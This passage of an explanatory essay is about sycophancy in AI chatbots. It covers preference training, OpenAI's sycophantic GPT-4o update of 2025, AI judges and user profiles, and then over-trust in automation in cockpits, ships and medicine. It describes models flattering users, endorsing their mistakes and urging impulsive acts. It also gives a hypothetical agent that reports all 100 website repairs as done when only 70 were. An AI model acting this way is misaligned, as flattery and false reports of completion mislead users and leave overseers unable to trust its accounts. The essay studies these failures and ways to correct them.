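Shapira and colleagues tested how often preference models reward agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to a previous answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available preference models. The replies that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

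They then applied a simple form of optimisation called best-of-N, in which a model writes N replies and the preference model picks the one it scores highest. A larger N led to more sycophantic answers on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and fewer where correction had. The third premise therefore holds, but on most of these prompts training would amplify correction.

That may explain why measurements of whole training runs give mixed results. Sharma and colleagues found that best-of-N sampling with Claude 2's preference model reduced two of the forms of sycophancy they measured, while reinforcement learning increased two, including how often the model repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. *Don't Blame The Preferences* reports three tests of sycophancy on three openly published models before and after preference training. Across the nine comparisons, sycophancy rose in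 four, by 4.2 points on average, fell in four and stayed the same in one.

Average scores can also be a poor guide to the effect of strong training. Suppose a chatbot has ten equally likely ways to agree with a mistaken user. Nine are plausible, and each would beat the correction in 60% of comparisons, while the tenth is absurd and would win 1%. The absurd reply scores so badly that agreement has a slightly lower average score than correction, so very gentle training would make agreement a little rarer. But with β at 1, training nearly eliminates the absurd reply and promotes the other nine, which raters find hard to recognise as flattery. A chatbot that agreed 30% of the time would then agree about 37% of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible.

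The argument's conclusion also needs amending, because in the mathematics the size of the drift depends on how divided the model's answers were before training. The same training that raised agreement with the user from 30% to 76% would raise it from 1% to only 7%. A model that almost always gives the right answer would therefore change little, even if no rater could check that answer. The drift should be greatest on questions where the model's answers are divided and the raters lean towards the user. Those questions probably overlap a good deal with the ones that are hard to check.

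### Agreement learned by imitation

If preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, most of it must have come from somewhere else. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, the models had reached at least 92% of their later sycophancy score by the end of supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. One of them, SmolLM3, gave up a correct answer under pressure 24.5% of the time just before this fine-tuning and 53.4% just after.

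The researchers looked for the cause by identifying a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, then measuring how strongly each training dataset evoked it. Fine-tuning and preference data evoked it to a similar degree on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. In all three models, the four datasets that evoked the pattern most strongly came from fine-tuning. These datasets tended to be subjective and to contain words such as "pleased" and "glad".

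This does not fully rule out human ratings as a cause. Larger AI models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the sample replies, so the small models may have picked up a tendency to agree indirectly. The three models are also small, with three to eight billion parameters. One result fits neither explanation well. OLMo 3's final training stage rewarded answers a computer could verify, yet it added 11.7 points on the test of agreement with users' opinions, more than any other stage.

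A more direct experiment shows how imitation can make a model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer, with instructions to keep their meaning and accuracy the same. They then trained five models to imitate the new replies, without using any ratings.

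The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. Their error rate rose by 7.43 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The average is below the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief.

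Only some of these extra errors count as sycophancy under the changed-view test. In one analysis, the warm models' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than the originals' on plain questions, and 12.1 points higher when the message contained both a wrong belief and an emotion. Only the difference, about 5 points, depends on what the user said about themselves. The remaining errors are harmful but do not favour the user's view.

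Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether retraining in any style would have done the same damage. They trained three of the models on "cold" versions of the conversations, which were direct and emotionally neutral, and the changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Response length explained little of the warm models' higher error rates. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, apart from the smallest model on one test. A developer who ran only those tests would therefore have missed the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

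The difference between content and tone is useful for judging a single reply, and LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an MIT project that measures sycophancy in each. But the warmth experiment suggests that training a model's tone can change its content too. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that, because people often soften the truth to be kind, a model trained on human writing may have learned kindness and softening the truth together. Another possible explanation is that earlier preference training had already taught the models to put warmth before correctness.

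### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An episode at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives developers a reason to keep worrying about ratings, even though the three open models in *Don't Blame The Preferences* might suggest they can stop. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to its model GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

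OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. The update also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

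As a hypothetical example of how this could happen, suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.3 above agreement, while the thumbs signal scores agreement 0.5 above a correction. If the primary signal has a weight of 80% and the thumbs signal 20%, the correction scores 0.14 higher overall. At 60% and 40%, agreement scores 0.02 higher, and training starts to favor it. A developer who tested the thumbs signal only at the lower weight would have seen no problem.

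Several checks failed to stop the release. OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly covered harm done by malicious users. A small number of ordinary users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The company later called this "the wrong call".

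The trial was badly suited to catching this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. A model that had learned to please its users should do well on all of these measures, because they reflect approval.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

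OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes. But the account fits the conjecture about raters. Shapira and colleagues expect agreement to be rewarded most when the rater is the person who wrote the message and holds the belief, as is the case with a thumbs-up.

### AI judges and user profiles

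A developer can also replace human raters with a language model that grades replies by written criteria. Shapira and colleagues see this as a way to avoid inheriting raters' biases, but in *From Preference Data to Personalization* the criteria themselves rewarded agreeing with the user. The researchers chose 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had a model write grading criteria for each without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

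For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model to express it and another to express its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to express the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to express the opposites. The difference was modest, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values and still growing. The researchers had picked those values because they were likely to favour sycophancy. When they tested 20 values chosen at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it. An AI judge therefore does not necessarily reward flattery, but a developer who uses one to make a model kinder may also make the model somewhat more flattering.

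A model can also become more agreeable after its training ends. Many assistants now keep a profile of the user or a record of earlier conversations, and add it to each new question. The Meta researchers tested 14 commercial and open models on 3,298 messages, each written to draw agreement from a model with a particular fictional person. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that person just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and thousands of words of unrelated science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement, so the effect did not come from the extra text alone.

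All 14 models agreed more with the matching profile, by anywhere from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, their rates of inappropriate agreement already ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. On average, the models gave in more to users who seemed closed to disagreement (34.2%) than to users who seemed open to it (14.0%), though people who resist correction arguably need it more. These figures are useful for comparing models, but they are not estimates of how often ordinary users meet flattery, because the people are fictional and the researchers designed the messages to invite agreement.

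OpenAI reported that users' stored memories had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad increase.

### Agents that report on their own work

An AI agent carries out a multi-step task, such as repairing a website, and then reports what it did. Users usually hope to read that the job is finished. If they cannot inspect the work, the report may be the only account of it they see, so the first premise applies especially strongly.

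Suppose two agents each receive 100 website repair jobs, and each completes 70. The first reports 70 successes and 30 failures, while the second reports 100 successes. If training rewards the approval of customers who read only the reports, the second agent will score higher. A developer could instead reward the repairs by running automatic tests on each website, but both agents would then earn the same score, since the tests measure only the repairs. To favour the honest agent, the developer has to compare each report with the test results and count false claims of completion, of which the second agent made 30.

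A test that varies the customer's opinion would not catch this agent, because it reports success to everyone, just as the aid described earlier praises every plan. The benchmarks in *Don't Blame The Preferences* and *From Preference Data to Personalization* do not cover such reports either. A low score on them is weak evidence about an agent's honesty, since a model that readily corrects a user's history might still overstate its own success.

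### Correcting for agreement

People often approve of the more accurate answer. A person who asks for a spreadsheet formula will soon find out whether it works, and will give it a thumbs-down if it doesn't. Crowdworkers reliably preferred corrections of easy misconceptions, and preference models favoured the correction on well over half of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tried. A developer who removed human ratings altogether would lose this useful information.

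One correction leaves the ratings alone and changes the score. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of any reply that agrees with a user who is wrong. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of e^(β × score) over the original model's agreeing replies, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting replies. In the example where raters choose agreement 55% of the time, λ is 0.2, equal to the lead that agreement had gained. The chatbot then keeps agreeing with mistaken users 30% of the time. The penalty prevents the rise to 76% but doesn't reduce the agreement that was already there, which made up most of the agreement in the open models.

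This result is theoretical, but Shapira and colleagues point to earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement did reduce sycophancy under best-of-N. Sharma and colleagues had tried a simpler method, placing a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation before the preference model scored it. The model then selected less sycophantic replies. Without the request, Claude 2's preference model, choosing from 4,096 replies by a model instructed to flatter, picked a sycophantic one for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions, while a perfect judge would have had to do so for about 25%.

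OpenAI's remedies were mostly procedural. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good. In its first post, it had also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help where users eventually learn how the advice turned out, although long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval.

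The wide spread among the 14 models suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal. Outsiders can't easily tell which choices matter because, as Raphaël Raux of the MIT project told LaMontagne, developers disclose little about how they adjust sycophancy or whether the adjustments help.

The penalty also depends on detecting, during training, when the user is wrong and the reply agrees with them. Shapira and colleagues warn that selective framing can make agreement hard to detect, and that the model may learn to take advantage of a detector's mistakes. A developer can start from a list of known answers for questions of fact, but for the man with the café, somebody would first have to work out that he can't afford the rent.

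## Over-trust in aids built for accuracy

A pilot can come to trust a terrain warning system too much, even though nobody trained it to agree with her. If it is right for long enough, she will probably stop checking it and turn her attention to something else. She may then not notice when it fails.

### Watching a machine that seldom fails

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first experimental evidence that such complacency harms performance. Forty people each flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions, with three jobs to do at once. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel supply by hand. For the third job, an automated routine watched the engine gauges for malfunctions, and the participant had to notice and step in whenever it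 missed one.

For some participants the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either about 88% or just over half. For others it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants with the constant routine noticed 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the changing routine noticed 82%. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught nearly every failure, however reliable the routine was.

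The less reliable routine could therefore give the better overall result. Out of 100 malfunctions, the constant 88% routine misses 12, and a person who notices a third of those lets about 8 through. The changing routine misses about 30 on average, but a person who notices 82% of those lets only about 5 through. These figures are rough because they assume that the 33% applies equally to both constant versions. Low reliability isn't desirable in itself, since with a routine that constantly caught about half of the malfunctions, about 30 would go undetected on the same assumption.

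Some of the people with constant automation had a routine that missed nearly half of the malfunctions, which does not quite fit the idea that people neglect to check an aid because it is good. Steadiness also seems to matter. Users learn nothing new by checking an aid that always performs the same way, but a sudden drop in its performance gives them a reason to keep checking.

Real equipment fails far less often than this routine did, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Participants doing all three tasks were worse at noticing that failure than at noticing malfunctions when they ran the engine themselves. More of them noticed it when it occurred in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. Participants who only monitored the engine did about equally well in both periods.

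De Waard and colleagues (1999) found something similar with 20 drivers in a simulator, where an automated system controlled the car's speed and its distance from other vehicles. When the system failed to respond in an emergency, only half of the drivers took over to avoid getting dangerously close to the car in front.

An earlier experiment had found no such effect. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) asked people to watch a simulated air traffic display for two hours, with or without a computer that warned of aircraft on conflicting courses. The computer failed twice, and the people using it detected the conflicts about as well as those working without it. This is probably because the aid's users had no other task to turn to, though two hours of watching a screen may have tired both groups.

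### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey's review of these findings, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), explains them mainly in terms of attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Both experts and novices show it, and simple practice does not eliminate it. They argue that automation bias, which other researchers had usually treated as a separate problem of decision-making, depends on similar lapses of attention.

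On this account, skipping checks leads operators to skip more of them. An operator skips a check because she is busy, and nothing goes wrong because the aid was right. Each time this happens, she saves effort and sees no harm, so she learns to check less, until the aid fails.

Some of this neglect is sensible. Suppose checking an aid's output takes six seconds. If the aid is wrong one time in ten, catching an error takes a minute of checking on average. If it is wrong one time in a thousand, catching an error takes 100 minutes, which the person could spend on other things. Whether the checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error would do, so 100 minutes may be too long to spend catching a spelling mistake but not an engine fire.

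A person can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows. Someone who expects a normal reading may glance at an abnormal one without registering it. A count of glances can therefore overstate how closely a person is monitoring.

### Omission and commission

In the engine-gauge experiments, the automation failed by doing nothing. An aid can also fail by giving a wrong instruction. An experiment that the psychologist Linda Skitka published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999 tested both kinds of failure. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

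Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They followed a moving circle with a joystick, reported when they passed points on a map, and watched four gauges. Over the eight flights, 100 events needed attention. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

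When the aid stayed silent, the students using it missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, or 41%. Students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, the students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, or 65%. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

The students who followed a wrong instruction could not reasonably have thought that the aid was more accurate than the gauges, because they had been told that the gauges were infallible, and nearly all of them remembered that the aid was not. On average they also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* that other experiments have found the same tendency. They suggest that people expect automation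 to be perfect and so judge its mistakes harshly.

These students relied on the aid too much, even though their estimates of its reliability were too low. Asking people how reliable an aid is would therefore not have revealed the problem. Omission and commission errors were both more common among students who felt the aid let them hand over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map. They seem to have known that it would sometimes fail, but not to have kept that in mind while flying.

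Professional pilots can show the same gap between what they believe and what they do. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit's alert system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, though they later wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

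A second person doesn't necessarily help. In another of Skitka's experiments, pairs of students made about as many omission and commission errors as students working alone. The co-pilots had arithmetic problems to solve as well as instruments to watch, so their attention was divided too.

### How reliable an aid has to be

Despite these errors, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the students without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed.

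By these figures, the students gained about 0.13 correct responses for each event on which the aid worked and lost about 0.52 for each event on which it failed. At those rates, the aid would do more harm than good if it worked on fewer than 80% of events. The real break-even point for this task was probably lower, since people would presumably follow a less reliable aid less often.

Wickens and Dixon (2007) looked for the reliability below which an imperfect diagnostic aid stops helping. They collected 35 comparisons from 20 studies of people's performance with and without such an aid. The benefit fell steadily as reliability fell, and it reached zero at a reliability of about 70%. Below that, people did worse with the aid than without it. Zhang and colleagues put the threshold at 70 to 75%.

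An aid can make people perform worse even though they could ignore it. Wickens and Dixon found that performance followed the aid's reliability most closely when people had a lot to do. They concluded that busy people rely on a poor aid to save effort for their other tasks. That can be reasonable if the other tasks matter more, but it is not clear that relying on the aid helps with those tasks or saves effort. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid followed the moving circle no better than those without it, and they found the work just as difficult.

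Even an aid that carries no information can slow people down. In one of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues asked 36 students to sort shapes into two categories, sometimes with suggestions from an aid that was right half the time, no better than a coin toss. The students gave correct answers more slowly with this aid than with none. The researchers excluded four students from the analysis who, on difficult shapes, were wrong more than half the time when a more reliable aid misled them, taking this as a sign that they were not engaging with the task. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of how efficiently people process information, but a study of over-trust needs to keep people who stop engaging because an aid is doing the work.

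The 70% figure is an average over many laboratory tasks and shouldn't be treated as a safety standard. An aid with much higher accuracy can still do harm, as the suitcase program did to sharp-eyed Anna. Someone who does little better than chance might gain from a program that is only 65% accurate.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The *Royal Majesty*, the cruise ship that Lee and See describe, left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with about 1,500 people on board. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, the antenna cable of its satellite navigation receiver came loose within about an hour of departure. The receiver could no longer fix the ship's position, so it estimated it from the compass heading and speed. The estimates did not account for wind or current, which were slowly pushing the ship off course.

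The receiver chirped briefly and showed "DR", for dead reckoning, in small type on its display. No one on the bridge noticed the change. The autopilot kept steering by the receiver's positions as if they came from satellites. It would have raised an alarm if those positions had disagreed with its own estimates, but both now came from the same compass and speed readings, so they matched.

The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took the positions from the same receiver. A separate radio navigation system on the bridge, Loran-C, was working and would have shown the error.

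On the second evening, the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar at about the time and place he expected one, but it was a different buoy, miles from the one he had in mind. The officer who relieved him did not see the next buoy on the route but told the captain that he had, because the receiver showed the ship on its track. At about 10.25 that night, the ship ran aground on a shoal east of Nantucket Island, some 17 miles from where the officers believed it was, but nobody was hurt.

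The receiver's positions would have been wrong whether or not the officers trusted it, but their trust affected how they interpreted everything else. Because they believed they were on course, they took an ambiguous radar echo for the buoy they expected, and assumed they had overlooked a buoy that was missing.

The Safety Board named the officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge system as part of the probable cause. It also blamed the cruise line's failure to train them properly and faults in the system's design and operating procedures.

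### The dispute over complacency

Some human-factors researchers doubt that terms like over-reliance and complacency explain anything. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel (2004) argued in *Human factors and folk models* that "complacency" is a folk model, an everyday label that sounds like a psychological mechanism. An investigator may conclude that a crew was complacent because they missed a warning, then use their complacency to explain why they missed it. This explanation would fit any accident in which somebody failed to notice something, so no evidence could count against it. It also blames the crew's character and can distract investigators from features of the equipment, such as two small letters on a display.

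Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers had tied complacency to measurable behaviour and to conditions they could vary. The engine-gauge experiments support them. People missed a lot with constant automation and two other tasks, but almost nothing when they had only the gauges to watch. That difference would be hard to explain if complacency were just another name for missing things. Researchers can also measure monitoring separately from its results, for instance by tracking where people look. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found that when automation failed to flag a conflict, the air traffic controllers who missed it had looked less at the radar display.

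Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a harder problem in 2000. Calling an operator complacent requires knowing how much monitoring would have been enough. Suppose an operator has several instruments to watch and, given how rarely each one fails, the best plan is to look at a particular gauge once a minute. If a fault shows on that gauge for only 20 seconds, an operator who follows the plan perfectly will miss it two times out of three without being complacent. A low detection rate therefore doesn't show complacency by itself, and there is no such ideal plan to compare with the 33% in the 1993 experiment.

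The criticism therefore seems stronger against accident reports than against the laboratory work. The experiments show that certain arrangements make people miss more failures, whatever name the effect is given. "Over-reliance" is a fair summary of what happened on the *Royal Majesty*, but the shared compass and speed readings explain much more about how the error went unnoticed for a day and a half.

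### Doctors and AI advice

Recent experiments on aids built for accuracy have mostly moved from cockpits to medicine, where AI programs suggest diagnoses and doctors make the decision. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these ratings came from a new AI system, but the experimenters had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

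When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists were much less affected, but their share still fell by almost half, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Part of such a fall may come from losing the help of a correct suggestion, so researchers also need to measure how people do with no advice to tell whether wrong advice does active harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations pushed accuracy below their unaided level.

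A more direct method is to record a doctor's own judgement first and then see whether the aid overturns it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, did this with 28 trained pathology experts. The experts looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task, but this time they also saw an AI program's estimates. In both sessions, they worked under time pressure on half of the images.

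The AI program improved the pathologists' estimates overall, but its wrong estimates overturned correct judgements at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical specialties found rates between 6% and 11%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, though it made the resulting errors larger. Some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency, because a pathologist who estimates the same image twice, two weeks apart, will not always give the same answer.

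Rosbach and colleagues also examined how far the program's estimates pulled the experts' answers towards them. Researchers often measure this as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here, I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees the program's 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it completely. Using a related statistical model, the researchers found that the program's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's first estimate did. Its influence grew under time pressure.

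They describe this as a moderate anchoring effect, meaning that a number people have seen pulls their own estimates towards it. But they note that giving about half the weight to well-meant, independent advice is generally rational, and that people usually give advice only about 30%. Equal weighting is therefore weak evidence of over-trust. If the program is more accurate than the pathologist, she should arguably have moved further towards its estimate. The overturned correct answers are better evidence, because there the advice clearly did harm.

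Experts who were more experienced, or who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the program less, while those who felt more confident when using it relied on it more. A doctor's confidence in an assisted diagnosis may come partly from the aid, which makes her confidence a poor sign that she has checked the diagnosis.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases. All of them could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, and about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, while the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's suggestions.

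Physicians given the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The group with error-free suggestions scored 84.9% and the other group scored 14 percentage points lower, according to figures in a newsletter by the physician Bhargav Patel. The gap was 18.3 points for the accuracy of the leading diagnosis. These doctors had twenty hours of training and were free to ignore the suggestions, but the errors evidently still affected their diagnoses.

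However, the trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group working without AI. The 14-point difference therefore combines the harm of being misled with the loss of good help, and the trial cannot show that the physicians would have done better on their own. GPT-4o is now an old model, but that matters less here than in a test of the model itself, because the researchers chose the errors and measured how the physicians responded to them.

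### Language models and independent checks

Although the aid was a chatbot, this trial tested the older kind of over-trust, because the researchers planted errors that did not depend on what the physicians already suspected. In ordinary use, a language model may get a diagnosis wrong on its own or because the person asking has suggested the wrong one.

*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* reports tests of six language models on 1,273 medical examination cases, presented either as single questions or as conversations with a simulated patient. Switching to conversation alone changed accuracy by at most six percentage points, but all six models became markedly less accurate when the simulated patient's own thinking was biased. A real patient who is fairly sure that her chest pain is indigestion may therefore get a less accurate answer than one who has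 no theory. If the same model has answered her last twenty questions correctly, she also has the same reason as the pilot to stop checking its answers.

Fluent writing might worsen over-trust, since a confident paragraph can sound more certain than the evidence allows. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it reviewed tested directly.

The failures of the gauge routine, the cockpit aid, the ship's receiver and the mammogram suggestions did not depend on what their users already believed, so someone working from separate evidence can catch them. In Skitka's experiment, the aid failed to announce 6 events in 100, and students watching the gauges without an aid missed 3% of those events. If such a student had worked alongside the aid without seeing its output, the two together would have missed about 2 events in 1,000. Students who could see the aid's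 output missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, or about 24 in 1,000 of all events.

Two checks in medicine will often miss the same cases, even if they use separate evidence. A faint tumour, for example, may be hard for both the radiologist and the program to see. Still, a radiologist who writes down her own rating before looking at the program's can compare the two. If a chatbot has based its answer on what she told it she suspected, she would only be comparing her opinion with itself.

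## Why users take agreement as a sign of accuracy

People who ask a chatbot for advice often don't find out whether it was right. The man with the café may learn in a year or so that he should not have signed the lease. Until then he has no performance feedback, which is information a user later receives about whether the aid was right. But he can already see whether the chatbot agrees with his own opinion.

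Judging an adviser by how often it agrees with you can be sensible. If you are right more often than not, an adviser that knows the subject will agree with you more often than one that is guessing. However, this reasoning depends on the adviser having reached its answers without knowing yours.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose a user answers a long series of yes-or-no questions and gets 70% of them right. She can consult one of three aids. The independent aid works out its own answers and is right 80% of the time, whether or not she is right. The half-echo copies her answer on a random half of the questions and works out the rest the way the independent aid does. The echo always copies her.

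| Aid | Right | Agrees with her | Chance that she is right when it agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 62% | 90% |
| Half-echo | 75% | 81% | 78% |
| Echo | 70% | 100% | 70% |

The independent aid agrees with her when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of questions. The half-echo agrees with her on the half of the questions where it copies her answer and on 62% of the others, or 81% overall. It is right on 70% of the copied questions and 80% of the others, or 75% overall.

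If she never learns the correct answers and ranks the aids by how often they agree with her, she will put the least accurate first and the most accurate last. If she also takes the rate of agreement as an estimate of accuracy, she will think the independent aid is right 62% of the time, less often than her own 70%, and ignore it. Following it would have given her ten more correct answers in every hundred. Even a perfect aid would agree with her only 70% of the time, because it would contradict every one of her mistakes.

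The last column shows how sure she should be of her answer once the aid has agreed with it. In 100 questions, the independent aid agrees with her 62 times, and she is right on 56 of those, or 90%. The half-echo agrees 81 times, and she is right on 63, or 78%. When the echo agrees, she should be no surer than the 70% she started with.

When an aid agrees with her, she keeps her answer, so the harm comes from becoming too confident in it. Suppose she will act on an answer only if she is at least 85% sure of it. Only agreement from the independent aid justifies acting. If she mistakes the half-echo for the independent aid, she will act expecting to be wrong one time in ten, when she will actually be wrong more than two times in ten. The man with the café may have signed his lease because he was overconfident in the same way.

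### Newspapers and their readers

Economists have studied the same inference in people who read the news. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) built a model in which news outlets slant their reports even though readers want only the truth and the outlets want only a reputation for accuracy.

Their argument starts with a reader who sees a newspaper report that scientists have achieved cold fusion. If she thinks cold fusion very unlikely, she can reasonably conclude that the paper has poor sources or poor judgement, even if she would be delighted to have cheap energy.

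In the simplest version of the model, the truth is one of two states, and readers give one of them, R, a probability of θ. High-quality outlets always learn the truth and report it. Ordinary outlets get information that is right with probability π and can choose to report the opposite of what they found. Readers know all this but can't tell directly which kind of outlet they are reading.

When θ is 70% and π is 80%, readers expect a high-quality outlet to report R 70% of the time and an honest ordinary outlet to report it 62% of the time. If they initially give an outlet a 50% chance of being high quality, a report of R raises their estimate to 53%, while the opposite report lowers it to 44%.

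An ordinary outlet that wants a good name now has a reason to misreport findings that contradict its readers. It can't misreport all of them, because then only high-quality outlets would ever contradict readers, and a contradiction would be proof of quality. The outlet gains nothing from further slant once it reports R exactly as often as a high-quality outlet does. If readers never learn the truth, it reaches that point by misreporting this share of its contrary findings:

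share misreported = (2θ − 1)(1 − π) / (θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π)

In this example the share is 21%. It would be 29% if readers were 75% sure of R, so people get more slant when they believe something more firmly.

The slant lowers the ordinary outlet's accuracy from 80% to about 78%. Readers expect the slant, so their estimate of the outlet's quality stays at 50% whatever it reports, and slanting doesn't improve its reputation. But honest reporting isn't stable, because an outlet that readers believed to be honest would gain by slanting.

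Feedback changes this because readers who learn the truth can catch a false report, and in the model one false report proves that an outlet isn't high quality. Suppose the outlet shares its readers' initial belief about R, and its future income rises in proportion to its reputation. With the numbers above, it will report honestly if readers have at least a 38% chance of learning the truth.

Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore expect little slant in forecasts of weather, sport or share prices, and more in coverage of foreign wars or the effects of tax policy. They note that local sports columnists don't excessively favour the local team in their predictions. They also expect competition to reduce slant, because a rival can expose a false report. They found that television news before the 2000 US election treated the two candidates more evenly in more competitive markets. The Weather Channel's wet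 bias fits the theory poorly, since viewers learn the next day whether it rained. Quick feedback probably limited the bias, but the company also learned from it which mistakes viewers forgive.

A similar problem arises in firms that judge workers by their supervisors' subjective evaluations, as Prendergast (1993) describes in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*. If a supervisor can check a worker's findings only against her own information, a bonus for good work partly rewards matching what she already thinks. The worker then has a reason to guess her opinion and report it back to her. The firm offers the bonus to make him work harder, so it has to weigh effort against honesty. Prendergast shows that the firm may do best to give up incentive pay.

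Like the supervisor, users who click a thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply usually do so before they know how the advice turned out. Their ratings can slant the chatbot's replies without anyone intending it, whereas newspapers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model slant their reports deliberately. A chatbot can also give each user a different slant, while a newspaper prints one version for all its readers.

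### Advisers who agree

Surveys show that people trust sources they agree with. In one survey that Gentzkow and Shapiro cite, nearly 30% of conservatives but fewer than 15% of liberals said they could believe all or most of what Fox News says. For National Public Radio, the figures were under 20% of conservatives and over 35% of liberals. These people may be taking agreement as a sign of accuracy, as the model's readers do, or they may just enjoy hearing their own views. A survey can't show which explanation is right, and it can't separate the effect of a source's agreement from the effect of its accuracy.

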